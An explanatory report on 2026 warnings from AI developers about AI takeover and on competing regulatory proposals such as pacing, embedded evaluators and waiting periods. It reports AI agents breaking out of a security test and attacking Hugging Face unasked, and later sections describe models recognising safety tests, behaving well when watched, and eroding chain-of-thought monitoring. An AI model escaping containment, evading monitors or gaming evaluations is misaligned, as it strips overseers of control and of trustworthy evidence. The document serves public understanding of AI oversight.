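# AI developers' warnings of an early AI takeover, and their use in arguments over how fast to regulate

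## What counts as a takeover warning, and what it means to regulate fast

Since 2023, the heads of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current models, have warned that such systems might escape human control. Some of these executives, and some of their current and former staff, now say the danger is months or a few years away. People on both sides of the regulation debate cite these warnings but often disagree about what they mean.

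One of the most specific warnings came on 12 September 2026 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A botnet is a collection of hijacked computers that an intruder controls remotely. Amodei was extrapolating from an incident that summer, when agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

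A takeover warning can contain a capability, a date, a probability and a harm, and it helps to look for each separately. Amodei named a capability (seizing and holding machines across the whole internet) and a harm, in dollars. His date, 6 to 12 months, is when a swarm might become able to do this. Whether any swarm would try is a separate question, and Amodei's forecast assumes one about as far from its developers' intentions as the agents in the summer incident were. He gave no probability. "My worry" and "could be" fit a 2% chance as well as a 50% chance, and a legislator deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which.

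Press coverage soon blurred these distinctions. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted Amodei's sentence in full, but its headline kept "could" and dropped "be capable of", so his date for when AI could have the ability reads like a date for the takeover itself. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, added the condition that the swarm might take over unless companies gave more time to safeguards. In the essay, the lack of guardrails affects how the damage would grow afterwards. Applying the condition to the takeover itself makes the warning harder to test, because if 2027 passed without one, that could mean either that Amodei was wrong or that the safeguards worked.

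Amodei has filled the four slots differently on other occasions. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he predicted that by about 2027 computing clusters would be large enough to run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed, and he compared them to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. If it chose to, this country "would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world". That loosely estimates the chance that an attempt would succeed, but not the chance that the AIs would make one. In another essay, Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of current models and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind", which gives legislators almost nothing to plan around.

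### The internet and the world

Taking over the internet is a smaller claim than taking over the world, and even the smaller claim needs pinning down. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, put it to people who work in computer security. Numa Dhamani of iVerify replied that the internet runs across so many separate networks and technologies that a single seizure is hard to picture, and that the more useful question is what "take over" means operationally. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed to running costs. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little once the machines are infected, whereas a swarm needs AI models and the computing power to run them. A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and cut it off; an attacker who downloads an open model escapes the watching but still has to pay for computing. (A swarm that broke into data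 centres might steal what it needed, so this leash could be looser than Lee suggests.)

Rahul Madduluri of the firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and that they could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. The damage could therefore reach Amodei's dollar figure even if the swarms never compromised most of the internet.

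If an AI swarm held most of the world's connected computers for a month, hospitals and banks would suffer badly and people might die, but this would not be human disempowerment as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it. Under that definition, people must lose their practical ability to shape important decisions and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. A temporary loss of control does not qualify, however much harm it does. Conversely, humans could remain numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered if nothing they did could any longer change the direction of events.

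Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a scale for such events that grades losses of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes less damage than the economic threshold US agencies use to define a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Amodei's botnet looks like a bounded case. Stix and colleagues left the disempowerment of surviving humans off the scale because it is so uncertain. This omission is awkward because many people picture that outcome when they hear the word "takeover".

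### The main terms

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting power over people or vital infrastructure against human wishes. An AI-run botnet that nobody could remove would count, because so much else depends on the internet. A botnet that engineers cleared in a week would be too short-lived to count. Human disempowerment is the most extreme form of takeover.

Loss of control is a state in which developers or governments can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. It may lead to takeover or have little effect. ("Developer" can mean a company that trains frontier models or a person who works at one.) Official definitions disagree about whether control must be lost permanently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) restricts the term to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its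 whole emergency response scheme on the difference between those two outcomes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers only to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which might be temporary. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also quote, is much broader and includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face meet the bill's definition but probably not the Safety Report's, because the economic damage was minimal. Two politicians who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened, and Stix and colleagues fear that loose usage will lead to false alarms.

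People can also lose control without an AI system taking it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems undermining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They argue that enough disruption by AI can cause the loss of the food supply even if no AI system gains control of anything. Amodei's September warning is about active loss of control, in which agents take something.

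Misuse is a different risk, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm. The same botnet could come from a criminal gang's orders or from agents acting unasked. Much of the evidence Sabin lists in Amodei's favour concerns hackers who use AI, so it is evidence of what swarms can do, but not that they would do it on their own. The two risks overlap in one case, when an individual deliberately unleashes a powerful system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) counts this among the routes to loss of control, alongside creeping dependence on automation and automated AI research that outruns its safeguards.

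Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Amodei wrote that this had begun across the industry, and gave it and the Hugging Face attack as his two reasons for alarm. A short timeline is a forecast that AI capable of takeover, or the step leading to it, will arrive within about five years.

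### Fast law, strict law and slow AI

The same person often asks for AI development to slow down and for governments to regulate it fast. Regulatory pace is how soon governments make binding rules and bring them into force. Stringency is how much the rules demand, from the disclosure of test results up to a ban. The pace of AI development is how quickly capabilities grow, which companies can change without any law. A parliament could pass a disclosure rule next month without slowing anyone down, or it could debate for five years and then forbid the training of larger models.

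Amodei's proposal mixes all of these. His main demand is pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within hours, writing that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC7 Los Angeles reported. But the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on its own that day was admitting embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. As Franzen noted, this did not slow the company's own training runs. Amodei also called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, a fairly modest rule. The slowing itself would come later, first through coordination among companies in democratic countries and then through agreements between governments. Campaigners overstate the essay if they cite it in support of a ban, as do lobbyists who cite it to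 show that the companies are already slowing down and need no law.

### Warnings before 2026

The worry is much older than the companies. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer questions so well that a listener would struggle to tell it from a person. He thought the danger of machines superseding humans was much further off, "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly come within the next millennium if it came at all. He proposed no remedy, and said that even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

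The American mathematician Norbert Wiener set no date either, but he described a mechanism. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine may finish its task before people understand what it is doing, so they may object too late to stop it. After 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them. Wiener imagined a machine that learned warfare from war games and won on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, because the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must first make certain that its built-in goal is "the purpose which we really desire". This is now called the alignment problem. Wiener also wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance, which is close to what Amodei now calls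 pacing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that has drawn 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not agree to this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for much faster work on governance, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. It therefore asked for slower AI development and faster regulation at the same time, with a very strict rule, the moratorium, as the fallback. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that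 the institute did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

The letter's signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but they did not estimate when this might happen or how likely it was. Amodei wrote in 2026 that pausing had "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and so gave safety researchers too little to study. He was objecting to the timing of the pause, which leaves open whether the signatories were right about the danger.

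Company heads including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement published on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its text, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed; Meta's leaders did not. The statement names extinction as the harm but does not specify a capability, date or probability. It also proposes no particular measure, which presumably helped so many people to agree, and a signatory could oppose every AI bill of the following years without contradicting it.

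In 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further than its earlier request and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

By late 2026 there were four competing views of the warnings. Some people, including Amodei, think the danger is serious enough to justify legislation while development continues. Others also believe the warnings, but conclude that development should stop. Critics of the companies discount the warnings as self-interested, a way to advertise powerful products or to obtain rules that keep rivals out. A fourth group thinks the speakers are sincere but wrong about how near takeover is, and expects hasty laws to do harm. These groups disagree about whether the companies' interests explain the warnings,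 how good the developers' forecasts have been, whether AI is already speeding up AI research, what the incidents of 2026 show about takeover, and how soon rules should come if the warnings might be right.

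## The developers' own case: what they warn of, by when, and what they ask for

People who want laws while development continues can take most of their argument from the developers' texts. The argument has four steps. AI is doing more and more of the research that produces better AI, so capabilities will grow faster. Alignment and monitoring are improving more slowly. No company can slow down for long by itself, because a rival would overtake it. The field can therefore slow only if the companies coordinate, and coordination that binds all of them requires governments. The leading developers broadly agree on the first three steps but disagree about the fourth, and Amodei changed his mind about it during 2026.

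### From disclosure to slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January essay behind his 2027 prediction, Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, by Quartz's count. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," he wrote, and he doubted that its political systems were mature enough to use it. Yet he did not ask anyone to slow down. As Puel (2026) recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he thought slowing was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on without restraint if democracies held back. By September he wanted governments to arrange a slowdown, and his reason was again competition.

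By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was calling for binding law. Scaling laws, the observed relationship between computing power and a model's general ability, had held for over a decade. He wrote that if they held for only another year or two, the likely result was "powerful AI", his other name for the country of geniuses. Congress can take several years to act, so powerful AI might well arrive before the law did. Amodei's view of the politics had changed because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he thought, proved that AI now mattered to national strategy.

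He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any company whose model exceeded a set amount of computing power would have to submit it to qualified outside testers, who would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The company would also have to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, regularly attack its own defences to check for weaknesses, and report safety incidents promptly.

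Until then Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents, and export controls on chips. Amodei defended this restraint by arguing that rules written before a risk takes shape tend to miss it. He had seen this happen at Anthropic when the company set itself a fixed list of safety requirements. Unimportant items could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. He therefore wanted to hold back tougher measures until AI systems looked less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which he thought might happen relatively soon. Three months later he was asking for more than the June essay contained.

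Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic had also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI. The company compared it loosely to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part, and that each would need a credible way to show it had slowed.

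In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies took up the same idea in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They gave no date. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the world could slow down if it chose to. Someone could support that request while opposing a slowdown now.

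Who signed matters more than the wording. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Fist and Khan note that OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts. The number of signatories eventually reached 1,386. In a personal comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the idea works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

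Google DeepMind's leaders have written less about this than Amodei has, but they have taken the same position. Jasjeet Sekhon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the statement and referred in a comment to "the coming intelligence explosion". He thought its risks were manageable only if people built the tools to pace the riskiest capabilities before they needed them. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, named Demis Hassabis among the AI leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

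### Pachocki's account of why alignment lags

The employees said that control might fail but did not explain why. Pachocki tried to explain it in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from early September that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he thinks the systems of the next few years will increasingly drive their own development. He bases this on OpenAI's internal results, so outsiders must take much of it on trust. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did publish some figures on its research agents in a companion post, where it stressed that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

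Pachocki sees alignment as the core problem of AI research and generalisation as the main difficulty. Developers can check how a model behaves in the situations they train it on, but they also want it to carry the right values into situations nobody foresaw. An AI that pursues its assigned goal very competently may still lack those values. OpenAI works on this by rewarding models for reaching goals and by improving what they absorb from the human writing they first learn from. It has also invested heavily in reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working towards an answer. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki admits that this monitoring is becoming less effective. If he is right, developers are losing one of their main ways of noticing misalignment as the systems become more capable.

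Pachocki also gave the best reason he could find for hurrying (reproduced in Willison, 2026), which is that other people's AI will be dangerous, and defenders will need powerful, aligned AI of their own to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. He accepted this, but refused to let it become "an excuse for recklessness". *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) appeared under a headline stating his conclusion that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI would withhold further scaling by itself where necessary, but he thought broader interventions were needed, including international coordination to enforce formal safety standards.

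Pachocki's main hope for closing the gap is the automated alignment researcher, an AI that does safety research. He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives this a lower priority because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research feel more urgent. Mowshowitz objects that those two look like very similar points on the technology tree. An AI that can do original alignment research could presumably do capabilities research too, so the remedy for the problem in the second step of the argument would worsen the problem in the first. A slowdown might ease this conflict if companies could reserve their best models for safety work, which is roughly what Amodei proposed in November.

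### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei rejected slowing down in January but has since changed his mind, though he still thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He judges a slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. In September he wrote that trying to solve alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Current models can deceive, manipulate and hack, and he calls them an almost endless gold mine for studying how AI goes wrong. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment. The public would also have more time to deliberate.

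This argument is plausible for laboratory research. An extra year is most useful while AI is capable enough to show the relevant failures but still weak enough for people to survive them. The argument is less convincing for government. The regulators and auditors that the 2023 letter also called for take years to set up, and that work can start before there is a dangerous model to study. In June, Amodei himself worried that even the latest policy moves were at least a year out of step with the technology.

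He would probably answer that early rules would have addressed the wrong risks, as Anthropic's own did. That is a fair objection to a detailed list of safety requirements, but a much weaker objection to setting up an agency with technical staff and the right to inspect, which could have worked out the details as the risks became clearer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still sees the obstacle he saw in January. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe development was impossible. But he now believes there is room to slow down without stopping.

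### The three steps of September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes a three-step plan, with each step needing agreement from more parties than the one before. Amodei did not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

The first step is for each frontier company to let evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which independently assesses AI models, work inside the company. They would check that it keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its training methods and finished models produce aligned behaviour. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. The evaluators are needed because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check that the rival is keeping it, and outsiders otherwise have almost no way to verify a promise about training runs. Anthropic has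 since begun working with evaluators.

Under step two, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei floated a cap on either the computing power a company spends on capabilities research or the capability level its models may reach without matching safeguards. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, and Amodei conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The most practical reason for involving the state is that even companies that all wanted to slow down together might need its permission.

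In the third step, the governments of the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In November Amodei restated this as cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. A Chinese negotiator might find that combination hard to accept, though Amodei could reply that the controls give the United States the time it would use.

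Much depends on this last step because American companies' leads are short. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that in November Amodei put the usual gap between American companies at a few months or less, and their usual lead over China at six to twelve months at most. A company that slowed down alone could therefore do so for only weeks or a few months before losing its lead, and all the American companies together could do so for perhaps a year. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would use up the whole lead over China, unless China slowed as well or export controls widened the gap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which makes an international agreement even more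 important.

Like Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Hassabis agreed within hours, as Trent (2026) recounts in a hostile commentary, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Those who agreed were endorsing a direction, and nobody can hold their companies to that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says only that Altman and Musk responded favourably.

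### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into a five-principle outline for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first is risk assessment. A company would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever it began training the model or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Anthropic had previously sought such assessments for models on sale. The change makes sense, since thieves can target a model that only the company's staff use, and such a model can do harm before any customer sees it. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a company test.

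The second is mandatory testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test each frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, as in the June proposal, and could now also block its training or its use inside the company. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any process will avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle them.

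The third would legally require every frontier company to have the embedded evaluators from September, who would judge whether the company's risk controls are adequate and work as the company describes.

The fourth, which drew the headlines, is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future. Companies have used AI for years to write code and tune their chips, so a law needs to distinguish ordinary assistance from a runaway process. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company produces a significantly more capable frontier model, during which the company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could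 extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, and lets its safety and security teams use the new model in the meantime.

In a model by Lifland and colleagues, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are highly uncertain. The researchers generously assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. A law that covered only "significantly" more capable models would give companies a reason to advance in small steps, which would shrink the delay. Even the modelled delays fall well short of a year or two, so most of the slowing that Amodei hopes for would have to come from the agency's power to extend the wait, or from the fifth principle.

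Under that principle, which is pacing itself, once a model reached a set level of capability, a qualified agency would stop the company from training or deploying it unless its safety and security had improved to match. Of the two methods he suggested in September, Amodei now prefers this one to a cap on research computing, because it rewards a company for making its models safer instead of just slowing it down. Lifland prefers the cap. The disagreement is partly about what a regulator can measure. Inspectors can measure computing power, but judging whether safeguards match a capability requires the same immature science as the second principle. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this idea, the most far-reaching in the essay, received the least attention.

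Amodei attached conditions on preemption (when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject) and liability that would affect any deal in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting a federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants to ensure that companies that comply with the new rules can still be sued for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He backed three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

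### OpenAI's different ending

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call human control the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Twelve days earlier, Altman had told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or design, and that he and Brockman thought handing it over would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

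*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles that Altman and Brockman propose. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second, which is very close to Amodei's fifth principle, is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity as a possible measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, reads the scheme as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since a threshold with a real test would be a limit. But Parekh finds no government role, waiting period or enforcement in the essay, and without those the companies would decide for themselves whether their safeguards were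 sufficient.

The developers differ on the fourth step of the argument. If competition prevents any one firm from slowing for long, a voluntary limit will hold only until one firm decides it can no longer keep to it. Pachocki recognized this in September when he asked for enforced commitments. Altman and Brockman acknowledge the danger but do not ask for enforcement.

### The dates, and which of them anyone can check

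The table lists the main warnings of 2026. Where speakers gave no number, the likelihood is in their own words. One entry comes from Trent's reporting rather than the essays. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the company, then agreed and gave his own figure.

| Speaker | Date (2026) | Event foreseen | Deadline | Stated likelihood | Request |
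|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January | Millions of superhuman AI instances, able to attempt a world takeover | About 2027 | "Fairly good shot" at succeeding, if they tried | Transparency laws and chip export controls (Anthropic's position until June) |
| Amodei | June | "Powerful AI" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely", if scaling laws hold | Mandatory testing; power to block releases |
| Employees of frontier companies | July | Capabilities accelerate beyond human control | None | "A real risk" | US support for international pacing tools |
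| Sekhon (Google DeepMind) | July to September | An "intelligence explosion" | None | "Coming" | Pacing tools built before people need them |
| Pachocki (OpenAI) | September | AI increasingly drives its own development | "Next few years" | "Likely", on the current path | Slower scaling; enforced safety standards |
| Hubinger (Anthropic) | September | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Above 10% | None attached |
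| Amodei | 12 September | A misaligned swarm able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | "Could" | The three steps |
| Altman (OpenAI) | November | Control passes to AI by accident or design | None | "Could" | Shared capability limits |
| Amodei | 30 November | AI builds its successors without people | "Near future" | "May" | The five principles |

Counted from their publication, Amodei's three dated forecasts point to similar times: about 2027, the twelve months from mid-2027, and the six months from March 2027. So over the year he changed his requests far more than his dates. An internet-wide botnet is a lesser feat than a country of geniuses, though, so it makes sense that he would expect it sooner.

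The September forecast is the easiest to check, because its window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. A summer without incident would not refute it, since Amodei forecast an ability and nobody will release a swarm of agents onto the internet to test it. Evaluators could test the parts of that ability in closed networks: whether agents can find unknown flaws in widely used software, copy themselves onto new machines, coordinate in large numbers, and keep their access while defenders try to remove them. If the best agents of September 2027 failed most of those tests, Amodei would have been wrong about the date. He would have one fair excuse, which is that he was extrapolating from last summer's pace of progress, and both his company and OpenAI have since held back some training.

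The June forecast depends on the scaling laws holding, which researchers can observe, and on agreement about what counts as a country of geniuses, which will be harder to reach. Pachocki's "next few years" could plausibly extend to 2030. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is the only number in the table, and no single outcome could contradict it, because an event with that probability usually does not happen but sometimes does.

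## The case for stopping development

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei published his three-step plan, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

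Coxon gave two dates, for different events. He wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which describes his colleagues' beliefs. He gave his own forecast in a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima republished, saying he thought the industry was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He meant the end of 2027, and he gave no probability that control would be lost by then.

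Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the company was making an honest effort but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. He called the risk from current models "low", which The Straits Times included in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) but many retellings left out. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) also changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens Hubinger's timeframe from ten years to about four.

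Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, said that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had produced no emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring a warning sign, and had suggested no legislation. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. But he thinks a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners sooner or later, however earnest its staff are, so his argument doesn't depend on evidence that Anthropic has already done so.

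Coxon believes that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Amodei could agree with that, and both men had signed the employees' statement in July. Coxon did not ask for a ban, so people who use his testimony to argue for stopping development need further arguments to reach that conclusion.

### Who may take the risk

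If Hubinger's estimate is right, a few companies are exposing eight billion people to a danger that almost none of them agreed to. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance of extinction is about 1% a year, roughly an average American's yearly chance of dying from all other causes combined. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, made a similar comparison in a Toronto lecture in November. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

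Coxon thinks private companies should not make this decision alone. In his thread, which 尹 (2026) translates into Chinese in *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职*, he calls entering the race's endgame an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack channel. Of his two employers, he says many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the scale of the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

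In February, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that a pause by one company would leave development to less cautious rivals. That is a fair point about one company, since the danger would remain if Anthropic closed tomorrow. But it is not a defence of the industry as a whole or an objection to a law that stops every company at once.

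Altman offered a different defence in October, when he told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Societies accept deaths from cars and medicines in return for their benefits, but governments set the terms on which people use them. A company that profits when the harm is accepted is badly placed to make that judgment for everybody.

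The argument from consent therefore supports a public decision on whether development should continue, but not necessarily a halt. A parliament could hear all the evidence and still license development. To rule that out, campaigners have to show that no licensing conditions would make the risk acceptable.

### Tests that a model recognises

Some of the developers' allies doubt that pacing would be enough. Christiano said that building AI as quickly as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip", and that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, finds these views hard to reconcile with a seat on OpenAI's board. Christiano shares the campaigners' alarm but does not conclude that development should stop. He explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI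 board* (2026) that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

One difficulty is that Amodei's proposed waiting period delayed the full automation of AI research by only about two months in Lifland's model, which would help little if humans could lose control of AI by the end of 2027. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* raises a deeper difficulty. It was written by an OpenAI researcher who has worked at the company for almost five years and helped pioneer the training of models to reason in a chain of thought. The statement welcomes the companies' proposals for outside oversight but argues that pacing will not limit long-term risk enough, because models increasingly understand their own situation. It says researchers are losing the ability to see how a model acts when it believes nobody is watching or controlling it. It predicts that researchers will build traps,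 models will recognise them and behave well, and alignment scores will rise like the scores on every other benchmark.

The author's argument for the danger rests on two premises. The first is that training gives models, and swarms of models, goals that nobody intended, and that they often do extreme things to reach them. The second is that being able to overpower humanity would give them many new and undesirable ways to reach those goals. These premises justify the modest conclusion that nobody should be confident a model will stay within bounds once it realises that people no longer constrain it. They do not establish the author's much stronger claim that such models would "probably" destroy humanity, because they leave open how extreme the unintended goals would be and whether a model would find people worth removing.

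The claim about testing has better support. Coxon called models' awareness of tests "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company also monitors models during training and everyday internal use.

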